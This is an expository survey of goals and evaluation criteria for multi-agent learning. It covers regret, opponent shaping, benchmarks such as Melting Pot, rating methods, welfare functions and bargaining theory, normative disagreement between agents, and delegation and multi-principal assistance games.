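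Regret's weakness appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300, and one that always defects earns 5 + 99 = 104. To calculate the cooperator's regret, we keep the opponent's 100 cooperative moves fixed. Always defecting against those moves would have earned 500, so the cooperator has a regret of 2 per round, while the defector has none.

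The error is to hold the opponent's moves fixed, since tit-for-tat would have answered defection with defection. Defecting is better against any given move, so every round of cooperation adds to an agent's regret, and a no-regret agent must eventually defect in almost every round. Shoham and colleagues concluded that the no-regret criterion rules out cooperation in this game. In the teaching game, the row player who earns 3 also fails the criterion, because Down would have earned her 4 against the same moves.

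### Naming the opponents in advance

Powers and Shoham proposed in 2005 that designers should say which opponents they care about. They call these the target opponents and make three demands, with ε as a small allowance for error:

- Targeted optimality: against any target opponent, the agent earns within ε of the most it could earn.
- Safety: against any other opponent, it earns at least its security level minus ε.
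- Auto-compatibility: it does well when it plays a copy of itself.

This criterion is useful because it makes the designer's assumptions explicit. Powers and Shoham first proved that an algorithm could meet it in two-player repeated games when the targets were all opponents with fixed strategies. An agent can meet the criterion for those targets and still defect forever against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat isn't a target and defecting gives the agent its security level of 1. Later work added targets that respond to recent moves, and also covered games with more than two players.

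The list of targets can't include every opponent, though. One opponent might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent's best long-run average is 5 against the first, from defecting, and 3 against the second, from cooperating. The two behave identically until the agent defects, and by then it can no longer average 3 against the second. No learning rule can come close to the best result against both, so the designer must leave one of them out or accept a weaker definition of "best".

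### Correlated equilibrium

All the criteria so far assess what each agent does separately. Agents that can see a common signal, such as a traffic light, have more options. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by doing something else after learning its part. If σ is the probability of each combination, then for every agent i, every action aᵢ it may be told to take and every alternative b,

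sum over a₋ᵢ of σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

In the three-plan game, a coin toss that sends both agents to X or both to Z meets this condition and gives them the same average payoffs as taking turns, 7.5 and 3.5. Because the conditions are linear in σ, a linear programme can quickly find a correlated equilibrium of any game small enough to write down as a table, whereas nobody knows a fast way to find Nash equilibria of such games. Agents can also learn to play this way. Shoham and colleagues cite a rule called regret matching, in which an agent favours the actions that would have gained it the most had it played them in the past. When agents use this rule, their combined play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

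However, every lottery over X, Y and Z is a correlated equilibrium, so someone still has to set the odds. The coin toss isn't a good choice, because choosing Y five times out of six and X otherwise gives the row agent the same 7.5 and raises the column agent's average to 3.67. In the prisoner's dilemma the signal doesn't help, because an agent told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

### Shaping how a partner learns

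Some researchers have turned teaching into a method, known as opponent shaping. In the teaching game, let p be the probability that the row player chooses Up and q the probability that the column player chooses Right. Their expected payoffs are

row: 2 + 2q − p, and column: 1 − p − q + 3pq.

A learner that treats its partner as fixed sees only that raising p by a small amount lowers the row payoff by the same amount, so it reduces p to zero. But the column player is also adjusting q in whichever direction raises his own payoff. If his step size is η, his next value will be q + η(3p − 1). A row player who expects this will try to increase

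2 + 2[q + η(3p − 1)] − p.

This expression rises with p at a rate of 6η − 1. When η is larger than 1/6, she therefore does better by playing Up more often, because she loses less immediately than she gains from his next adjustment. A row player who looks more than one step ahead would benefit from playing Up more often even with a partner who adjusts more slowly.

Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced this idea in 2017 as learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents often learned something like tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Researchers also test such methods in the Coin Game. In Du and colleagues' description, two agents of different colours collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. If both take every coin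 they can reach, each earns 0 on average.

High reward from shaping is a doubtful measure of a good agent. The row player who averages 3.67 has shaped her partner more successfully than the one who earns 3, but she has left him worse off than if she had not tried to shape him. Stone also mentions the trouble that arises when several agents teach at once, such as two "bullies" who each insist that the other swerve in chicken, the game where two drivers head for each other. Two agents that each hold out for their own favourite plan in the three-plan game have the same problem.

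### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Shoham and colleagues advised researchers to test algorithms in experiments as well as against formal criteria, because algorithms that meet such criteria often fail in practice. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests that is the best-known attempt to do this for mixed-motive games. The set started with about 85 scenarios and has since grown to more than 250.

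Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the map with its rules and rewards, and a background population of agents trained by someone else. Designers can train on the substrate but not with the background population. Depending on the scenario, the agents under test are either visitors, a minority that has to fit in with the others' habits, or residents, a majority that has to cope with a few newcomers, who may be free riders. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents tested only with each other may increasingly overfit to one another's behaviour while their designers believe they are making progress.

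The score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it leaves out their partners' losses. In the Coin Game, a visitor that takes a coin of its partner's colour raises its score by 1, and the partner's loss of 2 isn't counted. This way of scoring resembles the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda, with the background populations as the target opponents.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed a public contest based on Melting Pot. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. The organisers report that the winner had hard-coded solutions for particular substrates, which was possible because only the co-players were new in the test scenarios. Tešić and colleagues labelled each scenario by the social abilities it seemed to demand, then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's level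 of each ability from its pattern of scores. The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed, and some lower-scoring entries showed more cooperative ability.

These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to refine. The estimates also aren't enough to prove that any team deliberately aimed at the scenarios that needed no cooperation. But such a team would have been following the rules, since the contest rewarded high returns and relied on the scenarios to make cooperation profitable.

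### Counting cooperation

The organisers of a later contest, for agents built on language models, changed how agents were scored. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based situations, including haggling, agreeing on a pub and organising workers for collective action. Agents write what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. Contestants supplied only the code around the language model, such as memory and prompts, so a team couldn't win by paying for a stronger model. Contestants had not seen the final scenarios before.

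The organisers divided the possible strategies in each situation into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and Smith and colleagues define the score as the proportion of agents that play jointly cooperative strategies. The organisers designed the situations so that an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding mutual gains. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn agents and others that cooperated only if their partners did. A ranking round selected five finalists, which then played with each other to determine the winner. Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

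Smith and colleagues point out that counting cooperators avoids having to compare one agent's welfare with another's. However, the organisers then have to decide what counts as cooperation. In the three-plan game, a match on X, Y or Z would presumably count equally, so the score would not reflect the only thing the agents disagree about. Rival shops that agree to keep their prices high would also get full marks, unless the organisers had taken customers into account.

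### Scores from playing with oneself

In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on ten games. They asked each model to predict other players' next moves and also to play. The best model, OpenAI's o3, predicted 46.6 per cent of moves correctly. Xu and colleagues scored play on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a reference player they call optimal gets 100. On this scale, o3 averaged 31.4, while the 26 human participants averaged 62.7. None of the models is newer than the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the scoring method is still instructive.

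In the competitive games, a model plays a fixed opponent. In a small poker game, that opponent follows an equilibrium strategy, so the score reflects how often the model makes outright mistakes and can't be used to measure how exploitable the model is. In the mixed-motive games, each model plays with a copy of itself, and the pair is compared with a pair of cooperative agents.

| Game | Behaviour that scores 100 | o3 | Best model |
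|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Dilemma | Each agent takes only coins of its own colour | −0.4 | 33.1 |
| Monster Hunt | Both wait in the middle to fight the monster together | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Battle of the Colors | Both go to whichever block is closest to the two of them | 16.7 | 33.8 |

Coin Dilemma uses the payoffs of the Coin Game. An agent that behaves exactly like the reference would get 100 here, but it would lose 2 each time a selfish partner reached one of its coins first. Battle of the Colors resembles the three-plan game, because the red player earns 2 and the blue player earns 1 if they meet on the red block, and the reverse if they meet on the blue block. Meeting at the closest block works for copies that all follow that rule, but a stranger might not follow it.

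Xu and colleagues found that o3 collected coins more skilfully than the open-source model InternVL3-78B but behaved more selfishly and scored lower. Instructing o3 to be selfish or cooperative significantly changed its behaviour and results in these games. A low score may therefore mean that a model can't cooperate, or only that it wasn't instructed to.

### Rating agents by games and by votes

With many agents and many results, evaluators often want a single ranking. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating R and predicts that A's average score against B will be

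1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After each game it moves both ratings towards whatever would have predicted the result better. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a score of about 91 per cent. This works when strength is the same against everybody. Tešić and colleagues note that methods that average over pairwise results are very sensitive to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

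Three programs play rock-paper-scissors. One always throws rock, one always throws paper, and one always throws scissors. If all play each other equally often, their Elo ratings are equal. If somebody enters a second copy of the scissors program, rock wins two games out of three, each scissors program averages half a point per game, and paper wins only one game in three. Rock then ranks first, although no program has changed.

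Nash averaging avoids this by treating the ranking as a game. Two imaginary evaluators each pick a program, and each scores according to how often their program beats the other's. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has a minimax mixture, and the method uses the most even one if there are several. In the example, the mixture gives rock and paper a third each and splits the last third between the two copies of scissors. A program's rating is its average result against this mixture. All four programs get 0, and adding more copies of any of them doesn't change the ratings.

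Whether Nash averaging is better than Elo depends on the goal. KataGo beats amateur players, amateurs beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained to defeat KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. If every win in this cycle were certain, Nash averaging would rate all three equally. That is reasonable if the aim is to have no opponent who can beat you, but odd if the aim is to play well against ordinary opponents. For that second aim, Elo measured in a pool of ordinary players is the better guide.

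Both methods start from wins, which can mislead when players' interests are mixed. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects beats a tit-for-tat player by 104 points to 99, and tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of any partner. A rating based on wins would rank constant defection first, even though two tit-for-tat players earn 300 points each when they play each other.

Shayegan Omidshafiei, Karl Tuyls and co-authors designed α-Rank in 2019 for games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. It ranks strategies by their payoffs, using ideas from evolutionary game theory. In its simplest form, it models a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, and from time to time one member tries another. The more the new strategy earns compared with the old one, the more likely it is to take over. Strategies are ranked by the share of time the population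 spends using each one in the long run. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a defector among cooperators earns 5 to their 3 and tends to take over, while a cooperator among defectors earns 0 to their 1 and tends to disappear. So α-Rank puts defection first, even though a population of cooperators earns three times as much as a population of defectors. It measures which strategies survive, which may not be what a designer cares about.

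Another way to combine results is to use voting rules, which Marc Lanctot and co-authors proposed for AI agents in 2023. Each test produces a ranking of the agents, and an election rule merges the rankings as if they were ballots. Evaluators then don't have to decide how many points in one game are worth a point in another. But the method ignores the size of the differences between scores. If agent A scores 51, 51 and 0 on three tests and agent B scores 50, 50 and 100, A wins by two votes to one. The outcome also depends on which tests are included, so adding more tests of one kind of ability gives that ability more weight.

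### The same games with different rewards

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, directly measured how much a ranking depends on the chosen goal. They built 20 mixed-motive environments and trained 16 learning algorithms on each one three times, changing the rewards but keeping the rules and payoffs the same. Here πᵢ is agent i's own payoff, and Dᵢⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much agent i depends on agent j. For an environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the table compares the best independent learner, which trains on its own observations and rewards, with the best algorithm that uses a central critic with access to all agents' observations during training.

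| Reward | What agent i learns to maximise | Lead of the best independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Private | πᵢ | 8.1% |
| Integrated | πᵢ plus the sum of Dᵢⱼπⱼ over the other agents | −1.7% |
| Cooperative | the average payoff of all agents | −3.5% |

Independent learning looks best in the first row, and central training in the last. Pant and Yu report that the leading approach differed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. The gaps are often small, and the environments are simplified, with a single number for how much each agent cooperates. Even when all rewards were integrated, no approach was best in every type of environment. Independent learners led by 7.7 per cent in environments about trust and by 11.8 per cent in those about collective action, while central training led by 4.8 per cent where agents' payoffs were closely linked. In environments about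 reciprocity, the difference was too small to be sure of.

Reference points can mislead here too. In the five collective-action environments, Pant and Yu calculated a supposed upper limit on the total return, but one independent learner exceeded it by 0.62 to 1.29 per cent. The limit covered only agents that repeat the same action at every step, and this learner varied its actions.

The designer also needs a way to choose the weights. For an environment based on a joint venture between Sony and Samsung, Pant and Yu used historical records to set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's at 0.64. These weights describe how much each company depended on the other, but a designer who builds agents for both companies would still have to decide how much weight to give each company's payoff.

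## Whose interests should the goal serve, and how are they combined?

A designer can take the individual standpoint and serve one principal, or take the planner's standpoint and serve everybody whose interests count. This choice determines whether she needs weights like the ones Pant and Yu estimated for Sony and Samsung.

In the three-plan game, a planner who controls both agents can easily make them match, but she has to decide which match is best for the two principals together. A designer who works only for the row agent's principal prefers X, but she gets it only if the column agent's designer accepts it, and he has no reason to care that X is best for her client. To agree on a plan, the two designers need a standard that both find acceptable, so they face the planner's question too.

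### Three welfare functions and three answers

A welfare function turns several agents' payoffs into one number, which the planner then maximises. Three functions are especially common:

- The utilitarian function is the sum of the payoffs, u₁ + u₂.
- The Nash product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs the agents get if they fail to agree. In the three-plan game, both are 0.
- The maximin or egalitarian function is the smaller of the two payoffs, min(u₁, u₂).

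| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 7, 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Z | 5, 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The sum is highest for X, the product for Y and the minimum for Z. All three functions are impartial, meaning the result stays the same if the two principals swap payoffs. Impartiality can rule out some outcomes, as in a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11) described in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). An impartial planner treats (1, 11) like (11, 1), which is worse for both principals than (15, 10), so she must choose (15, 10). This argument doesn't rule out any of the matches in the three-plan game.

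### Tripling one agent's payoffs

Now suppose the column agent's designer multiplies all his payoffs by three.

| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6 | 16 | 60 | 6 |
| Y | 7, 12 | 19 | 84 | 7 |
| Z | 5, 15 | 20 | 75 | 5 |

The sum is now highest for Z and the minimum is now highest for Y, while the product is still highest for Y. But the column principal's preferences have not changed. He still ranks Z first and X last, and still finds Y as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Z and a one-third chance of X. A person's preferences determine her payoffs only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

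To use the sum or the minimum, a planner therefore needs to know how one principal's unit compares with the other's. The product doesn't require this, because tripling one agent's payoffs triples every product and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. That is useful when nobody can compare the two principals, but it is a drawback when a comparison is possible, because the product gives the same answer even if we learn that the column principal has three times as much at stake as we first thought.

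The same difficulty affects methods that aim for equal payoffs. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) starts from a game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody clears away waste. Training every agent to raise the group's average return can leave some agents cleaning all the time while others collect the apples. The paper's method computes two directions for adjusting an agent's policy, one that raises the agent's own return and one that raises the average. When the two conflict, the method follows the direction for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

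Kim and Sycara prove that, under certain assumptions, a small enough step lowers neither return and the gap between them shrinks to zero, so all agents end up with equal returns. One assumption is that such conflicts keep occurring as long as a gap remains. In the three-plan game, Z is the only match with equal payoffs, but after the tripling no single match has equal payoffs. Whether equal returns are fair depends on whether they are measured in comparable units.

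### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a planner should maximise a weighted sum of people's payoffs. He assumed that both the planner and the people she plans for value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. Her valuation W can then depend only on people's expected payoffs. If she tosses a coin between two options, everybody's expected payoff lies halfway between the two, and so must W. The same holds for any other odds, and only a weighted sum has this property (apart from an added constant, which makes no difference):

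W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

The minimum fails this test. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether two people receive payoffs of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The minimum is 0 either way, so the average minimum is 0. But each person's expected payoff is 5, so the minimum of their expected payoffs is 5.

The argument doesn't determine the weights. If the two weights in the three-plan game add up to 1, the weighted sum is highest for X when the row principal's weight is above 2/5, for Y when it is between 1/3 and 2/5, and for Z when it is below 1/3. Principals who disagreed about the plan would therefore disagree about the weights instead. Harsanyi proposed that the planner imagine having an equal chance of being each person. This gives everyone equal weight, but only once she has put their payoffs on a common scale. He thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's position, as they often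 do in daily life.

Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If two people have an equal claim to something they can't share, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, yet the sum of their payoffs is the same. Defenders of the sum reply that if people value having had a chance, their payoffs should include that value. This answers the objection but makes the payoffs harder to measure.

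### Nash's argument for the product

John Nash asked in 1950 what agreement two bargainers should reach. He proposed four conditions:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the situation is the same for both bargainers, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of one bargainer's payoffs doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements that the bargainers would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

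If the bargainers can also agree on lotteries, maximising the Nash product is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The three-plan game shows why. Scale invariance lets us divide the row payoffs by 7 and the column payoffs by 4, so X gives (1.43, 0.50), Y gives (1, 1) and Z gives (0.71, 1.25). The payoffs sum to 2 for Y and to slightly less for X and Z.

Now suppose every pair of payoffs that total 2 or less were available. This larger problem is the same for both bargainers, so by efficiency and symmetry they choose (1, 1). If we remove the pairs we added, (1, 1) is still available, so by independence they still choose it. Undoing the division turns (1, 1) back into Y.

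Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the independence condition in 1975. If X became unavailable, the most the row principal could hope for would fall from 10 to 7, but maximizing the Nash product would still give her 7. They proposed giving each bargainer the same fraction of the most they could hope for. With all three plans available, the agents would choose Y six times out of seven and X otherwise, for average payoffs of 7.43 and 3.71, about 74 per cent of the principals' maximums of 10 and 5. Without X, the row principal's average would fall to 6.18 and the column principal's would rise to 4.41.

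Stastny and colleagues compare the properties of these rules, all of which are efficient and impartial. The last column of the table shows whether a rule guarantees that nobody becomes worse off when the payoffs from an available option rise.

| Rule | Works without a common scale | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Nobody loses when payoffs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no | yes | no |
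| Nash product | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |

For example, if the column principal's payoff from Z rose from 5 to 8, Z would have the highest sum instead of X. The row principal would then get 5 instead of 10, although no payoff had fallen.

Another argument for the product doesn't depend on Nash's conditions. When two bargainers take turns making offers, their equilibrium agreement approaches the one that maximizes the Nash product as they become more patient. This makes the product a good prediction of what bargainers will do, but it doesn't make the result fair. Suppose the row principal could get 5 elsewhere if the talks failed. Among the three plans, X would then have the highest product of gains, (10 − 5) × 2 = 10. She would do better because she needed the agreement less. A designer who works for her may be content with that,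 but a planner would need a reason to reward her for having a better alternative.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a planner can do if she knows only how people rank the options. Suppose one person ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z, another in the order Y, Z, X, and a third in the order Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

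Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

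A common objection is that rankings leave out how much people care. The principals in the three-plan game rank the plans in opposite orders, and their rankings would be the same even if Y gave them 9.9 and 4.9, making it an obvious compromise. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if the planner knows how strong each person's preferences are, unless she can also compare that strength between people. If she can, the sum and the minimum both satisfy Arrow's conditions. The Nash product doesn't require this comparison, but it violates the condition about pairs, because its ranking of two plans also depends on what happens if the agents disagree.

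The theorem also requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, but majority voting works for some combinations. If the options lie along a line and everybody prefers options closer to their favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle. The three plans fit this pattern, with Y in the middle. If a third principal joined and liked Y best, Y would win a majority vote against either X or Z.

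### When two fair agents can't agree

There are good arguments for several welfare functions, so two reasonable designers might choose different ones. Suppose the row agent's designer thinks it fairest to maximise the lower payoff, while the column agent's designer thinks it fairest to maximise the sum of the payoffs. The row agent then chooses Z and the column agent chooses X. Both clients get 0 because these choices don't match, even though each designer has told her agent to accept the match that is worst for her own client.

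Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It arises in what they call bargaining problems, which are games with several Pareto-efficient equilibria that the principals rank differently. In a symmetric bargaining problem, where the principals could swap payoffs without changing the game, every impartial welfare function recommends a fair coin toss if the agents can use one. An asymmetric problem has no such solution. Their main example is a repeated version of this game:

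| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of the payoffs is highest if both players always choose B, while the smaller payoff is highest if both always choose S. Tossing a coin to decide between these outcomes gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the product.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the payoffs over 40 training runs. The agents used a version of tit-for-tat that learns to cooperate by maximising a given welfare function and punishes partners who don't cooperate. Some agents maximised the sum of the players' payoffs, and others maximised that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

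| Standards the two agents learned | Trained | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, sum | together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Sum, sum | separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Inequality penalty, inequality penalty | separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum, inequality penalty | separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the agents had different standards, they earned nothing, whichever player had which standard. The problem can also arise when nobody chooses a welfare function. Agents trained together with LOLA, which takes a partner's learning into account, averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34. When Stastny and colleagues paired agents from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, because some runs had settled on B, some on S and some on alternating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from different runs still cooperated. So although researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma to test cooperation,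 they can learn little from success in it about how agents handle normative disagreement.

In the repeated game, the agents at least didn't treat a different standard as defection. In a more complex version of the Coin Game, they sometimes did, and punished partners who were trying to be fair. The score in that game is the fraction of the best achievable welfare, measured by whichever of the two standards gives the higher fraction. When the agent in one of the two roles maximised the sum, the score was 0.82 if its partner also maximised the sum, but 0.12 if its partner had learned the inequality penalty.

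### Agents that accept several standards

One remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. In Stastny and colleagues' version, the agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner seems to be following another acceptable function, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in that set. In the repeated game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the Coin Game variant, when its partner could use either welfare function, the agent that maximised the sum scored 0.69, up from 0.12.

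But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If one agent accepts both standards and the other insists on the inequality penalty, they end up using the inequality penalty. Each designer therefore has a reason to list only the standard that favours her own client, and if both do so, their agents may again fail to agree. Thomas Schelling described the same problem in 1956, using the sale of a house as an example. A buyer's agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000 can force the price down to that level, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000.

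Designers could also agree on a standard before they train their agents, as suggested by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering caused by advanced AI. The group argues that powerful systems could end up in catastrophic conflict through incompatible commitments even if each served its own principal faithfully. The experiments show only that simple agents in small games can fail in this way. Each agent in the experiments also knew the other's payoffs, which real negotiators often conceal. More capable agents might discuss which standard to use, but each would still gain by holding out for the one that suits its principal.

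### Delegation games

Principals can do badly because an agent doesn't serve its principal, or because faithful agents fail to cooperate with each other. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish the first problem, control, from the second, cooperation, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A delegation game has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals, and only the agents act. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a scenic beach road, and they cause congestion if both choose the same one.

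| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road, which its passenger prefers. The cars compete for the empty Autobahn, but the passengers have no such conflict, since the same outcome is best for both.

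Giving each car its own passenger's payoffs would make the best outcome an equilibrium, but it wouldn't guarantee that the cars reach it. If the first car took the Autobahn and the second took the beach road, both passengers would get 3, and neither car could improve on that by switching alone. The cars could therefore stay at this outcome even if each served its passenger perfectly.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

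- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability shows how close an agent comes to its best reply, on a scale that starts at its worst reply.
- Collective alignment shows how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- Collective capability shows how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the highest total payoff, after allowing for their individual mistakes.

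To calculate individual alignment, we first put both sets of payoffs on a standard scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the overall size of what remains. If u is the agent's standardised payoffs, û the principal's, and ‖·‖ the ordinary distance, then

individual alignment = 1 − ½‖û − u‖.

In the route example, this gives about 0.24 for the first car and 0.90 for the second, so the measure correctly shows that the main control problem is in the first car.

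Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' welfare loss that depends on individual alignment and both kinds of capability. Even perfect scores on these measures guarantee only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals, which may not have the highest total payoff, because standardising the payoffs removes their scale. For example, if the column agent in the three-plan game works with payoffs triple those of its principal, it is still perfectly aligned with its principal, but two agents that maximise their own total payoff will choose Z instead of X.

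The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes, fixed three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure, but more with the two alignment measures than with the two capability measures. The researchers suggest that capability mattered less because coordination is easy in such small games. In practice, capability is harder to estimate than alignment, because an observer has to see how the agents perform both alone and together.

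### One assistant for many people

Sometimes an AI system serves several principals, as when a robot works for a family. Researchers have modelled the one-person case as an assistance game, in which the robot doesn't know the person's payoffs at first and tries to learn them from her behaviour. The two share the same goal, so she has every reason to show her preferences honestly. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people may lose this incentive when there are several of them, because the robot maximises a welfare function while each person wants the best result for herself and may gain by exaggerating her preferences.

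Suppose two people each set a thermostat to show a robot how warm they like the house, and the robot heats the house to the average of the two settings. Ann wants 22 degrees and Ben wants 18, so if both are honest, they get 20. If Ann sets the thermostat to 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by choosing a setting lower than he likes.

In a second 2020 paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that a common way of learning from demonstrations has the same weakness, and that a person can quickly calculate which false demonstration would benefit them most. They also apply a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard. Under this theorem, a rule that never rewards dishonesty must leave only two possible results, let one person choose among a set of options, or pick at random between rules of these kinds.

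Their way around the theorem is to learn from actions that matter to people in their own right. If Ann has to live for a week at the temperature she sets, pretending to like 26 degrees is unpleasant. They write a person's total payoff as

β × (payoff from her own demonstration) + (payoff from what the robot then does).

Suppose she makes a single choice, and all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. A dishonest choice lowers her payoff by at least β, and the robot's response can raise it by at most M, so honesty is always best for her when β is greater than M. Smaller values of β can also reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from 1/3 when β = 0 to 1/9 when β = 1.

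This works best when people do much of the work themselves. If a few demonstrations determine how a system treats a person for years, β is small and people gain by exaggerating. Honesty also doesn't make the principals' payoffs comparable. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's payoffs over all the options add up to 1. Someone who cares little about any of the options then counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

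### When the principals believe different things

Harsanyi's argument assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to what might happen. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that it fails when these probabilities differ. In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

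If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer this second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry it out. Whatever the colour, it will give Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, split it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and give it to her if her weight is above 2/3.

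For the plan to be Pareto-efficient by the principals' own expectations, the weights have to change as the robot observes the world. After the observations o, it should maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁ + w₂P₂(o)E₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i's original beliefs gave to those observations, and Eᵢ is the payoff that person i would now expect. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's expected payoff counts nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets the cake.

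Over time, this can shift almost all the influence to the person who predicts better. If Alice assigns each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob assigns each 0.4, her weight becomes about 58 times his.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived this result with rival countries in mind. Such countries might prefer sharing an AI system to racing to build their own if the shared system looked good enough to both, and letting each side bet on its own beliefs makes sharing look better. However, Alice and Bob both expect 27 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and a planner might refuse to act on it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals still accept it after losing their bets, which a country that had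 lost most of its influence over a powerful system might not do.

### Voting on how a language model behaves

Companies that train language models usually collect many people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They then train a reward model to predict these judgements and train the language model to score well on it. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argued that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, should guide this process. It could help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

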